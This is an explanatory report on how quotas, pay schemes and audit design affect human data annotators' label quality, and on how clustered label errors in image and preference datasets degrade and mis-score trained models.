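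The survey's organisers piloted it with union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists supporting organisations that build worker power as one of its goals. Nobody compared the respondents' labels with correct answers. The survey shows only that many respondents felt rushed and that some skipped work because of it. It doesn't establish the claim in the press release, Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), that workers' lack of control leads to higher-risk AI systems, though that may be true.

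Accounts from 2026 describe much the same conditions. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes doing AI training work that included matching images and reviewing a model's output. Software calculated performance from the time spent on each task and gave the task to someone else if Salomons went over the limit. Salomons types fast but still had to rush, and calls time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". This is one person's experience at an unnamed company, but similar conditions may be reaching better-paid workers. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, an interview with a Yale researcher on data work, Hendrix (2026) notes in the introduction that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

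### Whether hourly pay removes the pressure

Hourly pay can relieve the pressure to hurry that a piece rate creates. The workers Mao and colleagues studied took more time and found more dips when paid by the minute, but they had no target. Once a manager sets one, an hourly wage can create much the same incentive as a piece rate.

Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour, or $120 a day, and has a daily target of 50 images. Losing the job would cost them $3,000 in earnings while they looked for another. If each image below the target raises the chance of dismissal by a tenth of a percentage point, finishing one more image is worth $3 to them. A piece rate that paid the same $120 for 50 images would come to only $2.40 an image. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, the target rewards the annotator for speed but not for care, even though the wage looks flat.

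A cap on paid time has a similar effect. At $14 an hour, a wage some Telus workers reported, five paid minutes come to $1.17. If the Telus worker is right about the rule, a check that takes ten minutes earns only $7 an hour, so watching more of the video lowers the worker's hourly pay.

A target differs from a piece rate in one way: exceeding the target brings no reward. If the company raises the target whenever annotators beat it, they even have a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Wang and colleagues don't report annotators holding back.

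Managers have good reasons to set targets, since the buyer needs the images by a certain date and some people paid by the hour will work slowly if nobody counts their output. A target does little harm if it leaves enough time for the hard images. In the invented example, when half of the images are hard, an annotator with a target of 40 finishes in 6 hours and 20 minutes and has 100 minutes left to recheck the hard ones. A target of 50 leaves only 5 minutes, and a target of 65 takes over two hours more than the annotator has.

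## What hurried labels do to the model, and when more labels are worth it

An annotator who needs ten hours to label a batch carefully but has only eight will probably rush the hard images, since those take longest. The wrong labels then cluster on those images. A model can often perform well despite a surprising number of wrong labels if they fall at random, but it tends to learn mistakes that cluster.

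Researchers call wrong labels label noise. In the simplest description, every item has the same chance of being mislabelled. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) also lists descriptions in which the chance depends on the item, for example on how close it is to the border between two categories. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that difficult or ambiguous items attract more wrong labels. A daily target probably adds to the errors on these items.

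### Scattered and clustered mistakes

In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits after changing a fifth of the training labels. When they changed labels at random, the network still got almost 100% of new digits right. When they instead changed all the labels within groups of similar-looking digits, accuracy fell to about 80%.

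Research has found that a network's answer for a new image tends to be the most common label among similar training images. When wrong labels are thinly spread, correct ones outnumber them among those images, and the network still tends to answer correctly. But if an annotator labels every poodle a cat, most of the training images that resemble a new poodle will have the wrong label, and the network will probably call it a cat too.

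Suppose every image in a batch shows either a cyclist or a pedestrian, and 20% of the labels are wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that the model gives each new image the majority label of the 11 most similar training images. If the labelling mistakes are scattered at random, the model gets about 1% of new images wrong. Now suppose that a third of the images are blurred, and that annotators mislabel 60% of those and none of the others. The overall label error rate is still 20%, but the model gets about 75% of new blurred images wrong. More labels from the same annotators make this worse. If the model uses the 101 most similar images, it gets about 98% of new blurred images wrong, whereas it would make almost no errors if the labelling mistakes were scattered.

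The effect of hurried labels on the model depends largely on how annotators save time. If they guess at random between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" whenever an image is blurred, about half of those labels will be wrong, and the model will learn nothing useful about blurred images. The model will learn to miss blurred cyclists if annotators always pick "pedestrian" instead.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a condition that both of these annotators fail. The share of cyclists labelled as pedestrians plus the share of pedestrians labelled as cyclists must be below 1 for every kind of item, not just on average. On blurred images, random guessing gives 0.5 + 0.5 and always picking "pedestrian" gives 1 + 0, so both total 1, even though the average across the whole batch could be well below 1.

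Guesses on hard items can also cause mistakes on easy ones. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, analysed a model that separates two categories with a straight boundary, trained on data in which annotators agree on easy items and in effect label hard ones at random. If the hard items lie close together, a chance imbalance in their labels can shift the boundary and put easy items on the wrong side. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, an ideal learning method could misclassify about 1% of the easy items in an unlucky case, and the risk shrinks as the dataset grows. For the voted perceptron, an algorithm then common in language processing, they found in a simplified analysis that more data does not remove the problem. These are worst cases for simple models, so they don't predict how much accuracy a modern network would lose.

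### When the test set has the same mistakes

A buyer can't rely on testing to reveal a model's mistakes if the annotators who labelled the training images also labelled the test images under the same pressure. Suppose a test set has 200 blurred cyclists and the annotators labelled 60 of them as pedestrians. A model that makes the same 60 mistakes would score 100% on these cyclists, while one that recognises them all would score 70%, so the buyer would choose the worse model.

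In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used a simulation to demonstrate this effect. They created 3,000 examples with known labels, added the kinds of errors annotators make, trained a network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than its test score suggested, because it was sometimes right where the test label was wrong. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network did too, and its test score could be too high.

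Measuring agreement between annotators did not reliably reveal the problem. Reidsma and Carletta found that when the pattern the network had to learn was weak, its scores could be inflated even with a kappa above 0.8, the level many researchers in the field treated as proof of good data. They advise looking for patterns in the disagreements instead of relying on one overall figure.

The best-known count of errors in real test sets is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). They used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then showed the flagged items, or a sample of them, to five workers each. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. Their estimate for ImageNet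 was the 5.8% mentioned earlier. Experts then reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests a true rate nearer 20%. In most of these cases, however, the picture showed more than one thing and the original label was one of several valid answers.

Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 image models on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures. The model that agreed most often with the original labels fell to 29th place after the labels were corrected, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last place to first. The larger models seem to have reproduced the annotators' typical mistakes. The method may explain part of the change, since the software used the predictions of a similar model, ResNet-50, to find suspicious labels. On the full test set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking. A buyer can probably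 still pick the right model if few test labels are wrong, but may not if the wrong labels cluster on the cases it cares about.

### What a random audit misses

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items and gets all 900 easy ones and 80 of the 100 hard ones right. The annotator's accuracy is 98%, the standard that annotation companies told Wang and colleagues they usually met. A reviewer who rechecks 50 items at random will see about 5 hard items and 1 error. In about 35% of these audits, the reviewer will find no errors.

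If the reviewer instead checks 25 easy items and 25 hard ones, they will find about 5 errors, all on hard items. The chance of finding none is well below 1%.

| Audit of 50 items | Hard items checked | Errors expected | Chance of finding no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | About 5 | 1 | 35% |
| Half easy, half hard | 25 | 5 | Below 1% |

Five errors in 25 hard items is still a rough measurement, consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 9% to 39%. But it clearly shows that the problem is in the hard items. The reviewer can also recover the overall accuracy by weighting the results for easy and hard items by their share of the batch: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%. In this example, that estimate is typically off by less than 1 percentage point, compared with about 2 for a random audit.

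It is difficult to tell which items are hard before anyone has checked them. The time annotators spend on an item is an unreliable guide when they work to a target, because guessing on a hard image can take less time than labelling an easy one carefully. Software can help. In the experts' review of ImageNet, images that Northcutt and colleagues' software had flagged were 2.6 times as likely as the others to have a labelling problem.

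Checking hard items also makes it easier to tell good annotators from poor ones. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) analysed logs from Microsoft's internal labelling platform, covering 20 tasks, 3,000 workers, 2,700 items and 250,000 answers. They sorted workers and items into nine groups each by error rate, then compared each group of workers with the best group. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points of extra errors.

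| Items | Second-best workers | Middle group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Middle ninth | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Hardest ninth | 19 | 29 | 50 |

Abraham and colleagues did not publish the underlying error rates. If the best workers mislabelled 1% of the easiest items and the worst mislabelled 5%, a manager would have to check about 280 items from each to have a good chance of telling them apart. If the rates on the hardest items were 20% and 70%, about 12 items from each would be enough.

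The method partly produces this pattern, since an item that almost everybody gets right can't distinguish good workers from poor ones. Abraham and colleagues also counted the majority's answer as correct. The majority may sometimes have been wrong on the hardest items, and a worker who answered those correctly would have been marked wrong. Still, the results suggest that an audit of mostly easy items will make nearly all annotators look good.

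### Training on mostly wrong labels

The strongest evidence for volume comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They took correctly labelled images and added many copies with random labels. A network trained on handwritten digits got 91% of new digits right with 100 random labels per correct one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one.

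Rolnick and colleagues suggest that random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels all push it the same way. The network still learned when the wrong labels favoured one category, as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any other.

This tolerance requires a lot of labels. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 in total, to reach 90% accuracy on digits. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed about 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in total. For a given number of labels, correct ones always worked better.

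These experiments don't represent quota-driven errors well. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on the category but not on the image, whereas a hurried annotator makes more mistakes on blurred images than on clear ones. Rolnick and colleagues also kept the number of correct labels fixed while adding wrong ones, and they note that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining wrong ones. A rising target can reduce the number of correct labels, as in the earlier example of an eight-hour day.

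The correct label may still be the most common one on hard items, as it is when annotators get 80 out of 100 right. A large enough dataset may make up for the 20 mistakes if they are scattered among the hard items, but probably not if they all involve people pushing bicycles. Rolnick and colleagues also tested their networks on correct labels and say that experts still need to check test sets. A buyer can have this done fairly cheaply, because a test set is usually much smaller than the training data.

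### New items or second labels

A buyer with money for more labels can have annotators label new items or relabel old ones. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when the second option pays. If there are two possible labels and each annotator is right with probability p, the majority of three independent labels is right with probability:

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The table also gives the result for five labels.

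| Accuracy of one label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

The last row matters for hard items. If most annotators get an item wrong, asking more of them makes the majority answer less accurate.

Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling existing examples with labelling new ones, using simulated annotators on 12 datasets. On a mushroom dataset, relabelling worked better with 100 existing examples and labels that were 60% accurate, while labelling new examples worked better with 50 examples and 80% accuracy. Relabelling also makes more sense when the items are expensive to obtain, as when a carmaker must send out a car to film cyclists at dusk. When an item cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, taking the majority of five labels per item worked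 better than single labels on 11 datasets and equally well on the other.

They did still better when they gave the extra labels to items whose existing labels conflicted and whose answer the model was unsure of. Average accuracy was then 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) makes a stronger case for labelling new items. Its method trains a model on single labels, estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with the model, and then retrains the model, giving more weight to the better annotators' labels. In theory, when unlabelled items are free and annotators are all equally good, one label per item is the best use of a large budget if annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, one label per image remained best even though only one annotator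 in five was reliable and the rest answered at random. With a more standard method, several labels per image were better.

Khetan and colleagues also tested real workers' labels of objects in photographs. With a fixed budget of 35,000 labels, collecting one per photograph again worked best. This is stronger evidence than the simulations, because real workers make more mistakes on hard pictures. However, these workers may not have been working to a daily target.

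Both theories assume that an annotator's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard the item is. Sheng and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Khetan and colleagues set difficulty aside for simplicity. In the audit example, the annotator's 98% accuracy is far above the 82.5% threshold, but their 80% accuracy on hard items is just below it. Judging annotators by their agreement with the model could also penalise careful ones. If most annotators call a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian when the guidelines say cyclist, the model will learn to do the same, and the method will rate the one careful annotator as less accurate.

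A buyer who can afford 200 more labels for that batch of 1,000 has several options:

| Use of 200 extra labels | Likely result for hard items |
|---|---|
| Label 200 new items chosen at random | 16 more correct labels and 4 more wrong ones |
| Label 200 new hard items | 160 more correct labels and 40 more wrong ones |
| Get two more labels for each of the 100 hard items | About 90 correct instead of 80 |

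If the mistakes are scattered and new hard items are easy to find, labelling 200 new hard items is probably the best use of the money. The third option suits a buyer who has few hard items or needs them for a test set, but it works only if annotators make their mistakes independently. If they all take the same shortcut to meet a target, giving them more time or clearer guidelines would help more than ordering more labels of either kind.

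### Errors in preference labels

Preference labels seem to contain many more errors than image labels, though it is often unclear what counts as an error. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites reports of error rates above 20% in many datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the error rates in three sets of human judgments of text: 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. Some of these apparent errors are presumably differences in taste. According to the same paper, people typically disagree more about complex or ambiguous questions, so these errors also cluster on hard items.

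In a few cases the right answer is known. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, a task where a formula scores each attempt. The human choices contradicted the formula 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, more often than random choices would have. The people may have been careless, or they may have valued something the formula doesn't measure.

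Ordinary test scores can miss a large number of wrong preference labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models, which predict what people will prefer, on the HH-RLHF dataset after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which the paper considers too little to trigger a quality audit, yet the models' preferences flipped on 11% of pairs. Swapping half the labels, which left them with no information, made the models' scores follow answer length more closely.

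Consistent errors can do less harm than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded ratings scored 0.843 on a standard test. With ratings systematically shifted by various amounts, it scored between 0.808 and 0.846, but replacing half the ratings with arbitrary ones cut the score to 0.757. An annotator who rates every answer slightly too high still puts the better answer first, whereas one who saves time by always choosing the longer answer puts the worse answer first whenever it is longer.

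## Feedback and bonuses based on checked answers

An annotator who wrongly labels every blurred figure a pedestrian may continue for weeks without finding out. The companies that Wang and colleagues studied sent corrections back the next morning, and some US data workers had work rejected without explanation. If a vendor already knows the correct answers to some items, it can show annotators those answers as soon as they have labelled the items, or pay a bonus to those who match them. In experiments, feedback improved labels modestly. Bonuses helped in some designs, made no difference in others and in one case coincided with much worse work.

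### The face-labelling experiment

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of getting workers to take care with laborious images. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14. A photograph with 14 faces takes far more work than one with two, though it isn't necessarily harder to understand, and workers don't know how much work a photograph needs until they have searched it.

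The score for each face was the intersection over union, a standard measure of how well two boxes match:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Suppose a face is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a worker draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to the left. The two boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so the score is 82%. If the face is 20 pixels across, the same 10-pixel error gives a score of 33%. A missed face scores zero, so a worker who draws nine boxes at 82% and misses a tenth face averages 74%. Extra boxes drawn where there is no face do not affect the score.

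In the baseline group, workers earned 16 cents for an image with one to seven faces and 44 cents for an image with eight to 14. The pay averaged about 4 cents a face, but an image with seven faces paid only 2.3 cents a face. As the number of faces rose, workers spent less time on each one, missed more of them and scored lower. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest this happened because workers did not expect some images to need so much more effort than others, images with many faces were tiring, and the pay did not match the work.

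They then tried to fix these problems, with a separate group of workers for each method.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Visible gold: feedback on one image in five | 75.5 |
| Baseline | 73.7 |
| Tasks of up to three faces, which other workers had marked with dots | 71.7 |
| Pay of 4 cents for each face in the image | 69.1 |
| Tasks of up to three faces, with dots taken from the correct answers | 67.5 |
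| Low fixed pay, then a bonus for each face labelled correctly | 59.5 |
| Several workers in turn, each adding up to three faces or correcting earlier boxes | 55.6 |

Only visible gold beat the baseline. The result for small tasks with workers' dots (71.7) was not reliably different from the baseline, and the other four methods did worse.

Hettiachchi and colleagues blame the poor result of the later bonus mainly on the low advertised pay. A worker could earn 48 cents for an image with 12 faces, but only a few cents were guaranteed and the rest was a promised bonus. Workers were apparently unwilling to draw 12 boxes on those terms, even though the account offering the work had a 99% approval rate.

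When pay depended on the number of faces in an image, workers went first to the images with many faces, which they could find because Mechanical Turk lists tasks with different prices separately. This might help the buyer, since annotators on a flat rate tend to prefer quick images. But the payment depended on how many faces the image contained, not how many the worker found, so someone who stopped after eight of 14 faces still earned the full 56 cents.

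When several workers improved the same image in turn, some may have thought they were only checking it and declared it finished too early. Hettiachchi and colleagues don't explain why the small tasks failed, or why workers did worse with perfectly placed dots than with dots from other workers. That odd result is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points. The baseline group had only 24 workers, and workers could label as many images as they liked, so a few unusually careful people could have shifted an average.

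### Making visible gold work better

With visible gold, workers couldn't tell which images had known answers until they submitted their boxes. The screen then showed the correct boxes alongside their own. It also showed how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, and how accurate each remaining box was. Hettiachchi and colleagues also warned workers that poor results would bar them from future tasks, so the gain of 1.8 points over the baseline may come partly from that warning.

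They then varied when the gold images appeared. Putting them all at the start gave the same average score, 75.5, but quality declined as workers continued, as it did in the baseline group. Spreading them out kept quality steady. A mixed schedule placed them at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on for the first 50 images, then used one in 20. This gave an average of 75.7 and needed 11 gold images per 100 instead of 20. Replacing the warning with a bonus worth half the normal pay gave 74.7, not reliably different from the 75.5 with the warning.

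The final design used the mixed schedule with both bonuses and penalties, and scored 79.3. A banner showed each worker's running accuracy and quality tier, and the higher tiers earned bonuses. A worker who failed a gold image got another one immediately. The software blocked anyone who failed three in a row and had an average below the minimum.

Most of the extra improvement came on the images with the most faces, where the baseline workers had done worst. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers could see from the running average how much a few careless images could hurt them. Workers also finished slightly faster than the baseline group, taking 168 seconds per image instead of 183. But some of the gain probably reflects which workers stayed. Many left after a few images when they met visible gold, and the final design could expel the worst of those who remained. The experiment doesn't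 separate the effect of teaching workers from the effect of driving them away, and only the teaching would help a vendor with a fixed staff.

Gold images also cost money. If 11 of every 100 images have known answers, the buyer pays for 100 labels and gets 89 new ones, so each new label costs about 12% more. With 20 gold images the increase is 25%, before counting the work of preparing the answers. Workers who have seen a gold image can also warn others about it, and some use browser plugins to do so, so a vendor needs a steady supply of new ones. These have to include awkward cases, such as cyclists at dusk, because annotators won't learn to label those from images of cyclists in daylight.

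### Timing, detail and source of feedback

Visible gold gives immediate, detailed feedback without a human reviewer, but it requires a known answer. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues studied feedback on writing, which has no single correct answer. They describe choices about the feedback's timing (during the work or afterwards), detail (a bare accept or reject, or something more specific) and source (the buyer, other workers or the worker's own review). On Mechanical Turk at the time, workers typically got only an accept or reject, days later, when they could no longer use it.

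Dow and colleagues paid workers $1.50 to write six reviews of products they owned. One group got no feedback. Another checked each of their own reviews against a list of ten features, such as whether it compared the product with others. For a third group, an expert checked each review against the same list and added comments while the worker wrote the next one. The expert rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from.

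Reviews averaged 5.7 without feedback, 6.0 with the expert's feedback and 6.4 with self-assessment. Reviews were better with either kind of feedback than with none, but the difference between the two kinds could easily have been chance. The self-assessing group's ratings rose by about a quarter of a point with each review. Workers who received the expert's feedback revised more than half of their reviews, while the self-assessing group revised a quarter. However, rating the reviews took the expert about 60 hours.

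If a checklist works as well as an expert, it could save a vendor money. Annotators could be asked to confirm that they had searched the edges of an image or read both chatbot answers to the end. However, the comparison between people with and without feedback is not entirely fair, because Dow and colleagues excluded 25 people from the feedback groups for quitting early and nobody from the group without feedback for that reason. Their analysis covered 20 of the 67 people who started in the self-assessing group and 49 of the 67 who started without feedback. If weaker writers were more likely to quit, average ratings in the feedback groups would have risen even if nobody learned anything, as Dow and colleagues acknowledge.

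Self-assessment is also no use for measuring quality. Workers rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did, so a vendor that paid bonuses on these ratings would reward workers for overrating their reviews.

### When accuracy bonuses help

Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led people on Mechanical Turk to complete more tasks but did not improve their answers. They suspected that workers saw whatever pay was offered as the normal rate, so a higher rate did not motivate them to try harder. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), Yin, Chen and Sun found that even when extra pay depended on performance, its size alone affected neither quality nor effort.

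*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) showed in randomised experiments that bonuses for good work improve quality on some tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues explain the conflicting results by noting that many early experiments used easy tasks, whereas Ho and colleagues used tasks on which more time or effort produces a better answer. By this reasoning, a bonus might persuade an annotator to zoom in on a dark shape that could be a cyclist. It won't help if the image is too dark to tell, or if the guidelines don't say whether a person pushing a bicycle counts.

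Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study that found very engaged and very unengaged workers barely responded to bonuses, while those in between improved.

Neither of the simple bonuses in the face experiment improved the scores, even though extra effort surely helps people draw better boxes around faces. A lack of trust may explain the worse of the two results, because that bonus replaced most of the guaranteed pay instead of adding to it.

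Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested a bonus on top of full pay against better instructions. They recruited 307 people online to decide whether building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One version of the instructions gave clear rules: no steps, a doorstep no higher than 2 centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. A second left out the height limit and the handrail. The third gave only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help.

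Half of the people with each version could earn a bonus, which made six groups. Everyone got £4.50, and those in the bonus groups got another £3 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Clear rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, and the bonus raised it by about 2. The group with both did best, at 86.7%. The bonus made a statistically reliable difference only among people with clear rules, which makes sense, since extra effort helps little when someone doesn't know what the buyer wants. Rules mattered most on the harder images. For entrances with a barrier, average accuracy was 60% with the general standard and 76% with the rules.

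The bonus was expensive for what it achieved. It produced about two more correct labels per 100 images, and each extra correct label cost the researchers over £1 in bonuses, if most people with typical accuracy passed the check. The basic pay was 4.5 pence a label. Laux and colleagues note that a smaller bonus might work as well. They found that rules were more cost-effective than the bonus, not counting the cost of writing them.

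The experiment somewhat exaggerates the benefit of rules, because Laux and colleagues used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone with only the general standard could reasonably call a ramp without a handrail accessible and lose a point. But a buyer's gold questions also measure whether annotators apply the buyer's definition, so offering a bonus before explaining that definition would be unfair and probably useless.

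### How many checked answers a bonus needs

In Laux and colleagues' scheme, the check covered only ten answers, so luck had a large effect on who got the bonus. A person with a true accuracy of 75% had about a 53% chance of getting it, and one with 87% accuracy had about an 87% chance.

The same problem arises with gold questions. Suppose a vendor pays a bonus to annotators who answer at least 90% of them correctly.

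| Gold questions | Pass mark | Chance that a 95% accurate annotator passes | Chance that an 85% accurate annotator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 54% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 40% |
| 50 | 45 | 96% | 22% |
| 100 | 90 | 99% | 10% |

With 20 questions, a $10 bonus gives the less accurate annotator little reason to improve. Going from 85% to 95% accuracy raises the chance of passing by 52 percentage points, which is worth $5.20 on average. If the extra care takes half an hour in which the annotator could otherwise earn $7.50, the annotator loses money by improving. With 100 questions, the same improvement is worth about $8.90, which is more than the lost earnings. A vendor could instead raise the bonus, but it would pay more to the many annotators with 85% accuracy who pass by luck.

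According to the abstract of Ho and colleagues' paper, the effect of their bonuses did not depend much on the pass mark. Perhaps workers can't judge their own accuracy well enough to respond to small differences in the mark. The pass mark still determines how much the vendor pays and to whom.

The choice of gold questions matters at least as much as their number. Suppose a tenth of a batch is hard, and an annotator gets every easy item right but has only a 50% chance on each hard one. That annotator is 95% accurate overall and passes a random set of 20 gold questions 92% of the time. If half of the 20 questions are hard, the chance of passing drops to about 5%. An audit gains the same advantage by checking more hard items.

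Errors in the answer key can undo all of this. If the key is wrong on 2 of 20 two-choice questions, the chance that a 95% accurate annotator scores at least 18 falls from 92% to 43%. A perfect annotator would score exactly 18, and one mistake on a correctly keyed question would lower that to 17.

### Checking preference labels

A gold question needs a correct answer, but people can reasonably disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* offers a simple model of this situation. An annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Let p be the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first reply. The chance that this annotator chooses it is then:

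P(first reply) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

If nine in ten careful people would prefer the first reply, a labeller who is careful on 80% of pairs and picks at random on the rest chooses it 82% of the time instead of 90%. If careful people are split 55 to 45, the same labeller chooses the first reply 54% of the time instead of 55%, which makes the random picks almost impossible to detect.

The usual check is to have an expert judge the same pairs and count how often the two agree. In the model, the chance of agreement on a pair is:

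P(agree with expert) = (1 + cη)/2

Here c measures how clear the pairs are and how closely the expert's preferences match the annotator's. It is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where pₑ is the chance that the expert prefers the first reply. If both always make the same choice when careful, c is 1. If each prefers the same reply with a probability of 75%, c is 0.25.

The alternative in *How Humans Help LLMs* is a self-consistency check, in which the annotator sees some pairs twice without being told. The chance of giving the same answer both times is:

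P(same answer twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

Careful annotators may change their minds, and they give a different answer the second time with probability δ/2. The next table compares a fully careful annotator with one who answers a fifth of the pairs by coin flip. The last column gives the estimated number of checks needed to tell the two apart with a combined error of about 10%.

| Check | Agreement, fully careful | Agreement, coin flips on a fifth | Checks needed |
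|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unclear pairs (c = 0.25) | 62.5% | 60.0% | About 4,100 |
| Expert, clear pairs (c = 0.81) | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
| Self-consistency (δ = 0.02) | 99.0% | 89.2% | About 50 |

The paper's calculations used four real preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal examiner who knew how popular each reply was would need 100 to 500 pairs to assess one annotator. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean rechecking several hundred every week. The paper points out that a company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

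Self-consistency looks much cheaper, but that comparison assumes careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always chose the longer reply would get a perfect score, and this shortcut harms the model more than random guessing does. Annotators might also remember their earlier answers, or keep notes once they know about the check. The value of 0.02 for δ is optimistic if a careful annotator could easily choose either reply in a close pair. A sensible operation might use repeated pairs to catch random clicking and fewer expert checks to look for shortcuts.

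### Golden questions for preference labels

Some preference pairs have an obvious answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these pairs, which it calls golden questions, to check annotators' work. The answer must be nearly certain, so that a wrong choice indicates carelessness rather than taste, and the question must look like the others, so that annotators don't answer carefully only when they are being checked.

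Liu and colleagues use a reward model to predict which response in each pair people will prefer, then select the pairs for which the predicted probability is furthest from 50%. On most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The answer key could still contain errors, and they suggest that human experts filter the final set.

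They tested the idea on 90people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each person chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs, which answered questions about topics such as smuggling weapons or bullying a classmate. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. The golden questions looked like the rest for 45 people, while for the other 45 the same two questions contained an instruction to select a particular reply, a common attention check in surveys.

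| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, if both golden answers were right | Accuracy on the other seven, if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless people better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. But each person answered only seven other questions, so 11 points is less than one question, and 45 people per group is a small sample. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment shows which questions identify careful annotators, not whether the bonus made anybody more careful.

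A vendor also learns little from it about difficult pairs. Liu and colleagues chose all seven other questions to have fairly clear answers. A labeller might handle those carefully and still guess when two medical answers differ in one technical detail. This is hard to fix because the selection rule picks the pairs on which the reward model is most certain, which are usually the ones it needs the least help with.

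### All-or-nothing and proportional bonuses

Both papers also ask how much a company loses because it can check only a sample of the work. In their model, the company offers a contract and the annotator then chooses how careful to be:

annotator's benefit = G(w) − E(η)

company's benefit = μ(η) − w

The annotator is paid w, which is worth G(w) to them. E(η) is the burden of being careful on a share η of the items, and μ(η) is what that care is worth to the company. The number of items is fixed. Ideally the company would observe η and pay for the level of care it wanted, η*. Its loss, L, is its benefit in that ideal case minus its benefit when it checks n items.

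An all-or-nothing bonus pays a fixed sum to anyone who reaches a pass mark. A proportional bonus pays for each checked item that passes. For large n, the loss shrinks roughly as follows:

all-or-nothing: L ≈ k₁ / √(I × n × log n)

proportional: L ≈ k₂ / (I × n)

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the people and the work. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about the annotator's care. For the expert and self-consistency checks, it is:

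I = c² / (1 − c²η*²)

For a self-consistency check, 1 − δ replaces c. With the values used above for unclear pairs, one repeated pair gives as much information as about 66 expert checks if the company wants care on 90% of items.

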